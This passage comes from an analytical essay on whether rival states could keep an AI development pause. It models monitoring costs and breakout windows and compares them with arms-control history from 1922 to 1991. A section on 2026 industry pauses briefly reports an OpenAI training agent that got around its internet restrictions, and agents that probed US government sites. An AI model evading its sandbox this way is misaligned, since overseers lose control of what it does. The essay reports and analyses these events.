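At month 18.9, the response window falls to 6.89 months, the shortest that affordable monitoring can protect. By month 24, both countries would rather race than pay for adequate monitoring, because racing has a payoff of 1.0.

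A rule that looks strict at first can therefore become inadequate. Suppose negotiators require inspectors to detect any violation within a year, because a follower initially needs a year to catch up. If the follower begins cheating at month 12, it catches up after 8.61 months. Inspectors who discover the violation after ten months have met the requirement, but the leader has already lost its lead.

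Changes to the agreement or to the technology move the date at which cooperation stops being worthwhile:

| Change | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
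| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |

The proposed pause lasts 36 months. If monitoring costs half as much, the calculation stops at month 31.8 because a cheating follower could no longer catch up before the pause ends.

Shared safety research makes cooperation more valuable. The simulation suggests that if the follower matched the leader's safety research, the risk during a 36-month joint pause would fall by about a third. In the game, this reduces the chance of catastrophe under cooperation from 10 to 6.8 per cent and raises the payoff from 2.5 to 2.6. Each country then has less to gain by cheating and will accept more burdensome monitoring, which together reduce the shortest workable window from 6.89 to 5.44 months.

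The effect of restart time resembles the problem the United States faced in 1961. An AI company could probably stay ready more easily than a bomb laboratory, because it would still be running its models and doing safety research. But a leader that had dismantled its data centres would have to rebuild them, and Finke reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. Interpolation between Gan's results suggests that with a four-month restart delay, the agreement could hold for only about its first four months. With a delay of more than about five months, it could not hold even at the start.

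Based on the same construction time, Finke recommends that a state give four months' notice before leaving an AI agreement. That would be much better than the 49 hours the Soviet Union gave in 1961. But it would help only against a state that left openly, since one that cheated in secret would give no notice.

The window would also be longer if the follower could learn less from the leader. If learning closed half as much of the gap each month, the follower would take 14.9 months instead of 12 to catch a leader that had halted. Making all AI research public, as *AI 2040* proposes, could shorten the window.

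Limiting the growth of compute would be a more direct remedy. If the follower's research capacity stopped growing, its catch-up time would stay constant in this model. But companies and their customers would give up some of the benefits of existing AI, and secret improvements in algorithms could still shorten the time left to respond. Without a measure like this, the five-year pause in *AI 2040* would be difficult to sustain on these assumptions.

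### Why closer rivals have less time

Equal rivals may find it easier to agree on fair terms, but they have less time to respond to a breakout. The follower in the main example needs 12 months to catch up because most of its progress comes from learning, which slows as the follower nears the leader. A follower with as much compute as the leader could rely on its own research, which would not slow in the same way. If it were still six months behind in capability, it would catch a halted leader in 4.4 months.

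Deterring this stronger follower would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. At the original monitoring cost, the agreement could not hold for even one month. If monitoring cost half as much, a window of 3.45 months would be enough, so the two countries could at least begin.

When the countries are equal in capability as well, any secret progress puts the cheat ahead immediately. The response window is then zero unless a small lead is harmless. Gan therefore asks how large a lead a breakout must produce to be decisive, measured in months of full-speed progress from the start:

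| Lead needed to be decisive | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| 6 months | Never holds |
| 9 months | 5.7 |
| 12 months | 12.4 |
| 18 months | 22.8 |

A leader that worries about losing its advantage may have the most time to respond to a secret breakout while that advantage is large, which complicates the case for waiting until rivals reach parity. The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961 fits this pattern, since the American lead in weapons gave the United States several months to catch up on testing.

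A large lead can also weaken an agreement by giving the follower less to gain from it. In the main example, each country gets half of the control that remains after a race. If the leader could expect 55 per cent, the follower would get less from both cooperation and an open race, so a successful breakout would tempt it more. The last month in which an agreement could work would fall from 18.9 to 10.8, or to 2.9 if the leader could expect 60 per cent. Gan does not connect these shares to the size of the capability lead, so the model does not show which lead would let an agreement last longest.

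### How far to trust the dates

In the main example, the follower's breakout time is calculated, but the leader's is also assumed to be 12 months, however much compute it has. Extra chips would speed up a leader's secret programme too. If the leader's breakout time also shrank as compute grew, and 12 months' worth of progress were decisive, the agreement could hold only until month 12.4. The follower would then have more reason to worry about the leader than the leader would about the follower.

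The result also assumes that the leader loses decisively once the follower overtakes its frozen position, which is not always true in the simulation. Suppose the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits all 36 months before restarting. The follower passes the leader's frozen position but then has nobody to learn from, and its own research is only about 13 per cent as fast as the leader's. The leader retakes the lead and reaches the final level of AI first, at month 39.6. A breakout is decisive in this case only if the follower can use its temporary lead before the leader recovers.

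The game's payoffs are illustrative, and some do not match the simulation. The game assumes a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe in a race, but in the simulation it is 80 per cent. At 80 per cent, the leader would rather stay behind than restart and race, so its threat to respond to a breakout would not be credible at first. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race would be safe enough to make the threat credible. The agreement could then hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

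If the danger were much smaller, with development at full speed carrying a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe for the leader alone, cooperation would be worth less and the two countries would pay for less monitoring. At the original price, the agreement could hold only until month 0.1, or about three days. The figure of month 18.9 comes from choosing payoffs between these cases.

Other simplifications in the model could make agreement look easier or harder than it would be. Inspectors never raise a false alarm, and both governments believe every finding. In practice, governments may dispute evidence of a violation for months, which would use up some of the time left to respond. The model also treats each review separately, although countries that expected to renew an agreement many times would have more reason to keep it. Even when cooperation is possible, both countries might race because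 each expects the other to do so.

The finding that the window shrinks is more robust than any of the dates. Gan varies the follower's compute, the size of a decisive lead, the stakes and the leader's own window. In every case that starts with some time to respond, less remains after 24 months.

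## What happens when one side stops alone

A government that stops alone needs neither its rival's consent nor an agreement on inspections, but it gives up the chance to demand something in return. Truman's advisers rejected a unilateral halt to work on the hydrogen bomb because they expected the Soviet Union to carry on. Later governments tried unilateral halts, and their rivals responded in very different ways.

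### The American renunciation of biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon renounced biological weapons and limited American research to defensive work such as vaccines. The United States destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972 and converted the facilities to other uses, according to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*.

The United States was probably ahead when it stopped. It had run large trials of germ weapons over the Pacific in the 1960s, while Soviet biology was still recovering from Trofim Lysenko, whose rejection of genetics had become official doctrine under Stalin. Leitenberg testified to Congress in 2014 that both programmes had relied on classical selection to breed hardier and more virulent germs.

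The United States gave up little by stopping. It could deter a germ attack with nuclear weapons, and Nixon's advisers doubted that commanders could make much use of a weapon that acted slowly and depended on the weather. They also worried that further American work would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The United States was far ahead in nuclear weapons, so it had good reason to discourage a cheap substitute for them.

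Britain had proposed a treaty against biological weapons alone, separate from the talks on chemical weapons. The Soviet Union opposed this until 1971 and then helped the United States negotiate the final text. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing, producing, stockpiling or transferring these weapons, but it has no inspectors. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Inspection would have been difficult in any case, because a laboratory that makes vaccines looks much like one that grows germs for war.

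When the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, it was beginning a massive expansion of its own programme, which became the largest in history, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Its leaders set up Biopreparat, an organisation that looked civilian, to manage a secret project called Ferment. Leitenberg and Zilinskas (2012), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, say Ferment aimed to use genetic engineering to create germs that had never existed in nature. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked in the Soviet programme. In April 1979 a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores that killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

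Many who worked in the Soviet programme later said they had thought the Americans were cheating too. Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's deputy head, wrote in his memoirs that he and his colleagues thought Nixon's announcement was a trick. He changed his mind only in December 1991, when he toured the former American sites with a Soviet delegation and found no weapons programme.

American intelligence had encouraged this mistake. Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet general who secretly worked for the United States, passed Moscow false reports of a hidden American programme. Leitenberg and Zilinskas concluded that such stories led the Soviet Union to make more anthrax, at the least, and may have caused the massive expansion of its anthrax work (Bangor Daily News, 2012).

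The biological case is therefore a poor test of how a rival responds to a halt it believes is real. But the false reports only partly explain the Soviet programme. Soviet leaders who thought Washington was cheating could have refused to sign the convention. Soviet scientists also had their own reason to promote the programme, because it brought money to a field where their country was behind.

The United States and Britain learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. By then the Soviet Union had been cheating for well over a decade, but it had gained no advantage that American nuclear weapons could not offset. In January 1992 President Boris Yeltsin of Russia acknowledged that his country had been slow to carry out the convention, and in May he admitted that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak.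 In September Russia agreed with Britain and the United States to allow visits to suspected sites. The visits later broke down, and Russia never opened its military laboratories.

### Gorbachev's test moratorium, 1985 to 1987

The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev stopped nuclear tests on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to do the same. He extended the halt repeatedly. The United States carried out more than 20 tests in the meantime, and the Soviet Union resumed testing on 26 February 1987.

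The two countries had roughly equal strategic forces, though the United States had carried out more tests. American officials suspected that Moscow had timed its moratorium to follow a busy series of Soviet tests. They wanted to keep testing to check existing warheads and develop new weapons, including an X-ray laser for missile defence. They also remembered that the Soviet Union had ended the moratorium of 1958 by resuming tests in 1961.

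In 1986 Gorbachev tried to meet the objection about verification by letting scientists from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, set up seismometers near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. Washington still refused to stop its own tests, which it had said it would need for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union gave up almost 19 months of testing without getting a matching halt, although the project showed that foreign monitors could work on Soviet soil.

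### The matching cuts of 1991

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range missiles, remove tactical nuclear weapons (those meant for use in battle) from its ships, and take its bombers off alert. *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (Koch, 2012) describes crews at 11 bases taxiing their aircraft away from the alert areas the next morning. By that evening no American bomber was on alert, for the first time in more than 30 years.

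Bush challenged the Soviet Union to take comparable steps but did not wait for an answer. Gorbachev replied on 5 October with similar cuts and a new one-year halt to nuclear tests. Bush and Yeltsin announced further measures on consecutive days in January 1992. In a later policy brief, Koch calls the American measures "unilateral-reciprocal" and reports that the American stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, its largest reduction in so short a time.

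Both governments wanted to get rid of many of these weapons. According to the nuclear security organisation NTI, an American military study had found nuclear artillery troublesome, expensive and largely obsolete. The failed coup against Gorbachev in August had also convinced Bush that instability in the Soviet Union was a serious threat. Sokov and Potter, specialists on Russian nuclear policy, find that Moscow's reasons were much the same. The Soviet Union probably had many more tactical nuclear weapons than the United States, but it had scattered them across republics that were breaking away.

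Bush's own judgment also mattered, since the Pentagon's policy staff strongly opposed giving up nuclear artillery. In *Following START*, Fuhrmann and Early explain his decision with prospect theory, the finding that people take larger risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain. A president who feared losing track of thousands of Soviet warheads might accept the risk of moving first.

The 1991 cuts succeeded where the 1985 moratorium had failed, even though they were harder to verify. Seismometers could detect most nuclear tests, but neither side could count the artillery shells in the other's depots, and the 1991 pledges included no inspections. The United States later accused Russia of not fulfilling all of its pledges. The United States had kept a reserve of its own because Pentagon officials insisted on storing many of the warheads for ship-launched cruise missiles, and it did not decide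 to retire them until 2010.

The main difference was that by 1991 the United States no longer needed most of the weapons in question and had much less to fear from a Soviet attack. Even the American response to a test halt changed. A year after Gorbachev announced his second halt, Congress forced Bush to stop American tests too.

### Graduated steps

The psychologist Charles Osgood had proposed a method for this kind of restraint in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), which he called graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT. One side announces a small conciliatory step, invites the other to respond in any way it likes, and carries out the step on schedule whether or not the other has agreed. It keeps taking small steps for a while even if the other side doesn't respond, and takes bigger ones if the other side reciprocates. Each step should be easy to check,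 and none should weaken the first side's ability to retaliate. If the other side tries to exploit the restraint, the first side resists firmly and then resumes its offers.

A country risks less by halting in small steps, as an invented example shows. Suppose it loses 20 if it halts completely and its rival does not, and gains 60 if the rival matches it. If the chance of a match is 20 per cent, halting all at once loses the country 4 on average (0.2 × 60 − 0.8 × 20 = −4). If it instead divides the halt into ten equal steps and gives up after the first unmatched one, it risks only 2 and gains 10.4 on average (0.2 × 60 − 0.8 × 2 = 10.4).

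This works only if the country can see whether its rival is responding. If the rival pretends to match every step, the country takes all ten and faces the original loss of 20. The United States was in that position after 1972, although biological weapons never mattered enough to it for the loss to be serious.

| Unilateral step | Invitation to the rival | Could the rival check it? | Did the rival still want what it was asked to give up? | Response |
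|---|---|---|---|---|
| US renounces biological weapons, 1969 | Indirect, through support for a treaty | Poorly, and false reports contradicted it | Yes | Signed the treaty and expanded in secret |
| USSR stops nuclear tests, 1985 | Direct | Yes, with seismometers | Yes | Continued testing |
| US cuts tactical weapons, 1991 | Direct | Only in part | Mostly not | Announced similar cuts within eight days |

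Osgood's supporters also point to June 1963, when Kennedy promised not to resume tests in the atmosphere unless others did. The Soviet press printed his speech in full, and the two countries signed the partial test ban that August. But they had been negotiating over tests for years, and both had recently finished large test series.

In these cases, a first step worked when the rival was already willing to give up much the same thing, and it saved years of bargaining over exact terms. There is less evidence that such a step can persuade a rival to give up something it still values.

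Osgood proposed a series of steps, and Gorbachev's overall record fits that proposal better than the moratorium alone does. In December 1988 he announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops without asking for anything in return. The National Security Archive (2016) notes that Bush's 1991 measures took up proposals Gorbachev had made years earlier. Gorbachev's restraint may therefore have eventually helped win American trust, although the collapse of Soviet power in eastern Europe would have reassured Washington anyway.

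### When one AI developer stops

OpenAI interrupted its own training twice in 2026. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through scored attempts at tasks, for its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the pause to a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and to early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety policy. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold after the two weeks ended. It reported that its new monitoring used about 20 per cent as much compute as the work being monitored.

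Anthropic did not follow. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic argued its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause. Anthropic later suspended non-essential training, but in response to incidents with its own models, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in 北京商报 (Beijing Business Today).

OpenAI's second pause began after an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions on 20 September and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models (IANS, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026). The pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system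 can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. During the pause, OpenAI also delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model that its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026).

The September pause is good evidence that a leading developer can stop its most advanced training at short notice and restart it, even when it has close competitors. But the pause lasted only 11 days, whereas a leader that halts in Gan's model stays ahead for a year. ChatGPT and OpenAI's other products kept running, so the company kept earning revenue. It also needed to repair its own containment, which was a reason to stop regardless of what its rivals did.

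A state that halted for a year or more would have to worry about what a foreign rival was doing in secret, and no higher authority could make that rival stop. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, answer to the same government, which could require both to pause. The American government showed no interest in following OpenAI's example. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that President Trump said the country would not be "putting on brakes" because "we're leading China by a lot".

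OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", a condition that did not mention competitors. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards during development for any model that reaches the Critical level, and Fortune (2026) reports that this committed the company to pausing in August. But the framework also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Shapiro, writing for the website AiNews, objected that the provision makes safety standards contingent on what others do. In August 2026, OpenAI said it would revise the framework.

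Anthropic made the link to competitors more explicit in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions had committed it to stop training more powerful models if it could not make them safe enough. In the new version, Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones continued. It promised to delay its own development if it judged both that the risk of catastrophe was significant and that it was leading the race. A developer with a clear lead can delay without falling behind, but in a close race each company may doubt that it is ahead, so such a promise might never take effect.

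## Agreements that unequal rivals did sign

A government that stops alone has to hope that its rival will follow, whereas a treaty makes each side's restraint depend on the other's. Unequal parties made deals with unequal terms in 1922, 1968, 1972 and 1987. Many specialists think rivals will sign a treaty only when they are close to parity, but Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, question that assumption and urge the United States to consider unequal terms.

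### The Washington Naval Treaty, 1922

After the First World War Britain had the largest navy, but the United States and Japan were still building large warships. Japan's naval budget grew almost fivefold between 1917 and 1921, according to *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary of the 1922 Washington Naval Conference* (Costlow 2022). In 1919 President Wilson proposed more than 50 new first-line ships, enough to overtake Britain (Somogyi and Blanton 2022, *The Washington Naval Treaty*), but voters wanted lower military spending and the plan stalled. The American lead was therefore mainly in capacity to build, which neither Britain nor Japan could match if Congress decided to pay for the ships.

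Charles Evans Hughes, the Secretary of State, opened the Washington conference in November 1921 by proposing that the three countries scrap 78 capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), 30 of them American, and build no more for ten years. This would leave the three navies at a ratio of 10:10:6, or 5:5:3, close to their existing strengths. The World and Japan Database's *Treaty Between the Five Powers Concerning the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1922) gives the final limits:

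| | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The Japanese navy wanted a 10:7 ratio between the American fleet and its own. Its planners assumed that an attacking fleet had to be about 1.5 times as large as the defending one. At 10:7 the American fleet would be 1.43 times as large as Japan's, which seemed just safe enough. At 10:6 it would be 1.67 times as large, which was above the planners' threshold.

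Japan accepted a smaller navy in exchange for limits on bases, which partly offset the difference by strengthening its position close to home. A fleet that had crossed the Pacific would need somewhere to refuel and repair, and the United States agreed not to build new bases or fortifications in the Philippines or Guam. Britain accepted the same rule for Hong Kong, and Japan for its outlying islands. Hawaii was exempt. So was Singapore, because the British restriction applied only east of the 110th meridian.

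Japan also had good reason to accept a freeze, because it expected to fall further behind without a deal. Its naval leaders told Kato Tomosaburo, the navy minister and chief delegate, that they considered a 10:7 ratio essential but that Japan could not compete with the United States if the conference failed. Kato warned Tokyo on 1 December that a building race would push Japan below the 60 per cent it was resisting.

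Hughes knew much of this because American codebreakers, led by Herbert Yardley, were reading the Japanese delegation's cables. On 28 November Tokyo sent its delegates a list of fallback positions. They could accept 10:6.5, and then 10:6 if Japan kept its new battleship *Mutsu* and the Pacific defences stayed as they were or shrank. The codebreakers had decoded the message by 2 December.

*The Many Lives of Herbert O. Yardley*, a history from the US National Security Agency, implies that Hughes then only had to keep pressing. Markle (1985), in *Signals Intelligence and the Washington Naval Conference*, thinks the cables mattered less. Hughes had settled on his ratio before the conference and barely changed it, and the American ambassador in Tokyo was also reporting that Japan would compromise. The cables probably made it safer for him to hold out, and they gave him reason to think that limits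 on bases might win Japan over. He gave up little by offering those limits, since Congress was unlikely to pay for new Pacific fortifications.

Japan kept the *Mutsu*. To preserve the ratio, the United States completed two new battleships, Britain built two, and both scrapped older ships in return. The parties relied on spies and newspapers to check compliance.

The three navies soon competed in cruisers, which the treaty limited in size but not in number. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 closed much of this gap, but by then many Japanese officers regarded the ratio as a humiliation. Any party could end the 1922 treaty at the end of 1936 by giving two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934, three years after invading Manchuria, and the limits lapsed on schedule.

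Costlow argues that the treaty contributed to the Pacific war by discouraging the United States from building warships. In September 1941 Japanese officials warned in a government paper that the American navy would overtake Japan's after the following autumn, which was a reason to attack early. But the treaty had expired almost five years before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. Eric Edelman, a former Pentagon official, points out in CSBA's *Arms Control: Can Its Future Be Found in Its Past?* (2021) that the United States had chosen to build less than the treaty allowed. American shipbuilding capacity had helped persuade Japan to sign in 1922, and by 1941 the United States was using that capacity, which gave Japan a reason to attack.

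### The missile agreements of 1972

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements in Moscow. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty let each country defend two sites against missiles, a limit later reduced to one. The Interim Agreement set a five-year cap on the number of land- and submarine-based launchers for long-range missiles.

Each country was ahead in something the other feared. The Soviet Union had more missiles and, at its current pace, would have added another 1,000 to 1,500 during the five years of the Interim Agreement. The United States had more bombers and was fitting its missiles with multiple warheads. It was also better at the electronics and computing needed to shoot missiles down, although only the Soviet Union had a working missile defence, around Moscow.

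Moscow at first wanted a treaty on missile defences alone, which would have limited the American lead and left the Soviet Union free to keep producing missiles. Washington insisted on limiting offensive missiles too. Under the Interim Agreement the Soviet Union could have up to 2,358 launchers and the United States up to 1,710. The American missiles would still carry more warheads, because the two sides had not agreed to ban multiple warheads. The agreement did not cover bombers.

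American officials gave up their lead in missile defence reluctantly. *The Purposes of Arms Control*, by the historian John Maurer, describes how Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense, and his deputy David Packard wanted a system of 12 sites. The Senate approved the first phase in August 1969 only because the vice president broke a 50–50 tie. Laird and Packard concluded that Congress would pay for no more than two sites and decided to hold the Soviet Union to the same number.

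Moscow quickly accepted the idea of low, equal limits on missile defenses. When Congress then seemed willing to pay for more, the Pentagon demanded four American sites for every Soviet one. American negotiators later reduced the demand to two for one, but the Soviet Union insisted on equality, and Nixon and Kissinger concluded that it would accept nothing else.

The ABM Treaty still left the United States room to use its technical lead. Both countries could test permitted systems and research more advanced ones. Either could withdraw if its "supreme interests" were at stake. Soviet negotiators and American supporters of permanent limits thought this clause unnecessary, but officials in the Pentagon and on Nixon's staff insisted on it. They expected Congress to support a large defence system one day and wanted to hold back Soviet deployments until then. Others in the government supported the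 treaty because they thought missile defences were dangerous and should never be built.

Satellites did most of the monitoring, but they could not prevent every violation. The Soviet Union built a large radar at Krasnoyarsk, where the ABM Treaty did not allow one. The United States protested but stayed in the treaty, and Egel and Vaynman note that the two countries negotiated new treaties before Moscow dealt with the violation in 1989.

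The Interim Agreement expired in 1977, though both governments said they would keep to it while negotiating a successor. Its unequal launcher limits had been unpopular in Congress, which asked in 1972 that no future treaty give the United States lower limits than the Soviet Union. The ABM Treaty lasted until 2002, when President George W. Bush used its withdrawal clause. Finke quotes his explanation that the treaty hindered defence against "future terrorist or rogue-state missile attacks".

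### The treaty on intermediate-range missiles, 1987

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach all of western Europe but not the United States. NATO had no comparable land-based missile. In December 1979 it decided to deploy 572 American missiles in Europe from 1983, and offered to negotiate in the meantime.

President Reagan proposed in November 1981 to cancel the planned deployment of American intermediate-range missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped all its missiles of this kind. Soviet leaders refused to exchange existing missiles for planned ones. The American missiles began arriving in November 1983, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks.

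The deployment gave Moscow more to gain from a deal. The new Pershing II missiles could reach the western Soviet Union in about ten minutes, while the SS-20s threatened only America's allies. In December 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to eliminate all their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

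| | Soviet Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles destroyed | 1,846 | 846 |
| Warheads they could carry | About 3,150 | 846 |
| Could they reach the other country's territory? | No, apart from outlying areas | Yes, from bases in western Europe |

Under the 1987 INF Treaty, the Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many missiles as the United States, but it removed a threat to its own territory. Britain and France kept their nuclear missiles, which Moscow had earlier wanted to include in the count. Inspectors visited bases and, for 13 years, monitored the gates of one Soviet and one American missile factory.

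The American deployment only partly explains why the Soviet Union agreed. At first it ended the talks, which did not resume until 1985. Costlow gives more weight to Gorbachev's rise, since the American position had changed little between 1983 and 1987. The two explanations are compatible, because the deployment gave Moscow something to gain from a treaty and Gorbachev was willing to make concessions to get one. He had also dropped an earlier demand that the United States limit its research on missile defence.

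The treaty bound only two countries, which became a problem as others built similar missiles. Edelman describes how Russia complained about missiles in China, Pakistan and Iran, and how Moscow and Washington tried and failed to extend the treaty worldwide. Around 2008 Russia apparently decided to develop a missile that broke the treaty's limits. The United States spent more than five years trying to resolve the dispute and withdrew in August 2019. American officials also worried about China, which by then had a large force of the missiles that the treaty barred the United States from having.

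### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, is the most unequal of these agreements. Five countries may keep nuclear weapons, and every other member promises never to acquire them.

The countries without weapons received three things in return. The treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology and obliges members to share it. The nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament. Each country also gained some assurance that its neighbours would not build a bomb, which for many was probably worth more than the other two. A country such as Sweden or Australia could not have obtained that assurance from a superpower alone. Japan and West Germany, which had the industry to build bombs, could also rely on American protection.

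The countries without nuclear weapons still had some bargaining power over the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union first drafted it as a permanent treaty, but Italy and West Germany did not want to give up nuclear weapons forever before seeing how it worked. The final text set a term of 25 years, after which the members would decide whether to extend it. In 1995 they made it permanent, and the countries without nuclear weapons lost the option of letting it expire if the nuclear powers did not disarm.

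Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that members without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material from civilian plants. The treaty does not require the five nuclear powers to accept these inspections. West German and Japanese companies feared that inspectors would learn their industrial secrets while their American competitors went uninspected. In response, President Johnson offered in December 1967 to open American civilian plants to the same inspections. He excluded anything important to national security, so the offer made the terms fairer without exposing American weapons.

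These inspections covered only what countries declared. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while it was a member, and inspectors learned its full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency then developed a stronger inspection agreement, but members can decline to sign it.

The nuclear powers were slow to keep their side of the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The world had about 39,000 nuclear weapons that year and about 70,000 in 1986. The total has since fallen to around 12,000, but none of the five nuclear powers in the treaty has disarmed. India had objected to this imbalance between nuclear and non-nuclear states and never joined, nor did Pakistan or Israel.

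A member may leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests. According to Finke, only North Korea has used the clause. It announced its withdrawal in 1993, reversed the decision before it took effect, and withdrew again in 2003. Many governments do not recognise that withdrawal. Other members have faced penalties for breaking the rules while still in the treaty, such as the Security Council's sanctions on Iran.

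### What made these deals possible

| | Washington, 1922 | Missile agreements, 1972 | Missile treaty, 1987 | Non-Proliferation Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the sides exchanged | A larger American and British fleet for limits on Pacific bases | Limits on missile defence for limits on launchers | A larger Soviet force for American missiles within reach of Soviet territory | The right to build a bomb for technology, promises and restraint by neighbours |
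| Threat to build | American shipyards | American missile defence and Soviet missile production | American missiles already in Europe | Several industrial countries able to build a bomb |
| Monitoring | Spies and the press | Satellites | Inspectors and satellites | Inspectors at civilian sites |
| Term and exit | To the end of 1936, then two years' notice | Five years for launchers; six months' notice for missile defence | Unlimited; six months' notice | 25 years, later unlimited; three months' notice |

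In every case, each side got something it valued more than the likely result of no deal. The failed proposals, including the 1964 freeze and the ban on multiple warheads, usually did not offer this to both sides.

The leader also kept much of its advantage. Britain and the United States stayed ahead of Japan in battleships, and the five nuclear powers kept their bombs. In 1972 the United States kept its lead in warheads and could continue research on missile defence. Only the 1987 treaty abolished the weapon in which one side was ahead, and the side with fewer missiles had placed them where they were more threatening. None of these agreements required a leader to give up a monopoly in its most important weapon, as the plans of 1946 would have.

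Either side, whether ahead or behind, can make a credible threat to build. The American threat mattered in 1922 because the United States could outbuild Japan. In the 1980s the United States was behind in intermediate-range missiles, and its threat worked only after it had deployed some. Such threats are risky because a rival may respond by building faster, and talks that break off may never resume.

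Observation from outside made agreement easier in 1922 and 1972, but agreement was possible without it. The 1987 treaty could rely on inspectors because the two sides had found ways to limit what the inspectors saw. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspectors go mainly to civilian plants, and mainly in countries that have no nuclear secrets to protect.

Exit clauses probably helped reluctant governments to sign. Without one, American supporters of missile defence might have fought the ABM Treaty harder. But most arms treaties have an exit clause, so the clause alone does little to explain why rivals signed these ones. The length of notice matters more. The Washington Naval Treaty required two years' notice, which gave the other navies time to respond because a battleship took about three years to build. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months, much less than most countries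 would need to respond to a neighbour's nuclear weapon, especially if the neighbour had prepared before giving notice.

Finke notes that the Washington treaty was relatively successful and had no general right of early withdrawal. Finke would include such a right in an AI agreement only if a country outside it could realistically catch up. The 1987 treaty supports this exception, because both members became less willing to stay as other countries built the missiles the two members had given up.

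### Do states limit only what they no longer want?

The strategist Colin Gray argued that the rivals most in need of arms control are the least able to achieve it, because the quarrel that makes them arm also keeps them from agreeing. Costlow similarly objects that treaties mostly formalize decisions governments have already made. If both are right, these four agreements would show only that unequal rivals can sign a treaty when little is at stake.

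Unequal rivals have signed agreements that required them to give up little. In 1922, Britain was already cutting its navy, Congress did not want to pay for Wilson's ships, and Kato privately admitted that Japan could not afford its own building plan and that he wanted to scrap it "when given a chance". The 1972 cap on launchers barely constrained the United States, which was not building more. Most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty could not have built a bomb soon, and many did not want one.

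A government may want to stop only if its rival stops too. President Johnson wanted to avoid the expense of missile defence in the 1960s but feared that conservatives would punish him if the United States held back alone, so he needed an agreement to do what he already preferred. Similarly, Japan's navy could accept a smaller fleet in 1922 as long as the American fleet did not grow. Both cases fit the version of the arms race in which each side prefers mutual restraint but will arm if the other does.

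The 1987 treaty is the strongest counterexample to the objection. The SS-20 and the Pershing II were modern weapons, and NATO governments had deployed the American missiles despite enormous protests. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed them within a few years. But both sides gave up only part of their capability, because missiles on ships, submarines and aircraft could still reach many of the same targets.

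Gray's argument explains why the agreements collapsed better than it explains why rivals signed them. According to Costlow, Japan changed its official description of the United States from a "hypothetical" enemy to an "inevitable" one while negotiating the naval treaty, but still signed it in 1922. Hostility later helped end the treaty, after Japan's government had become more militarist.

### Arms control as a means to advantage

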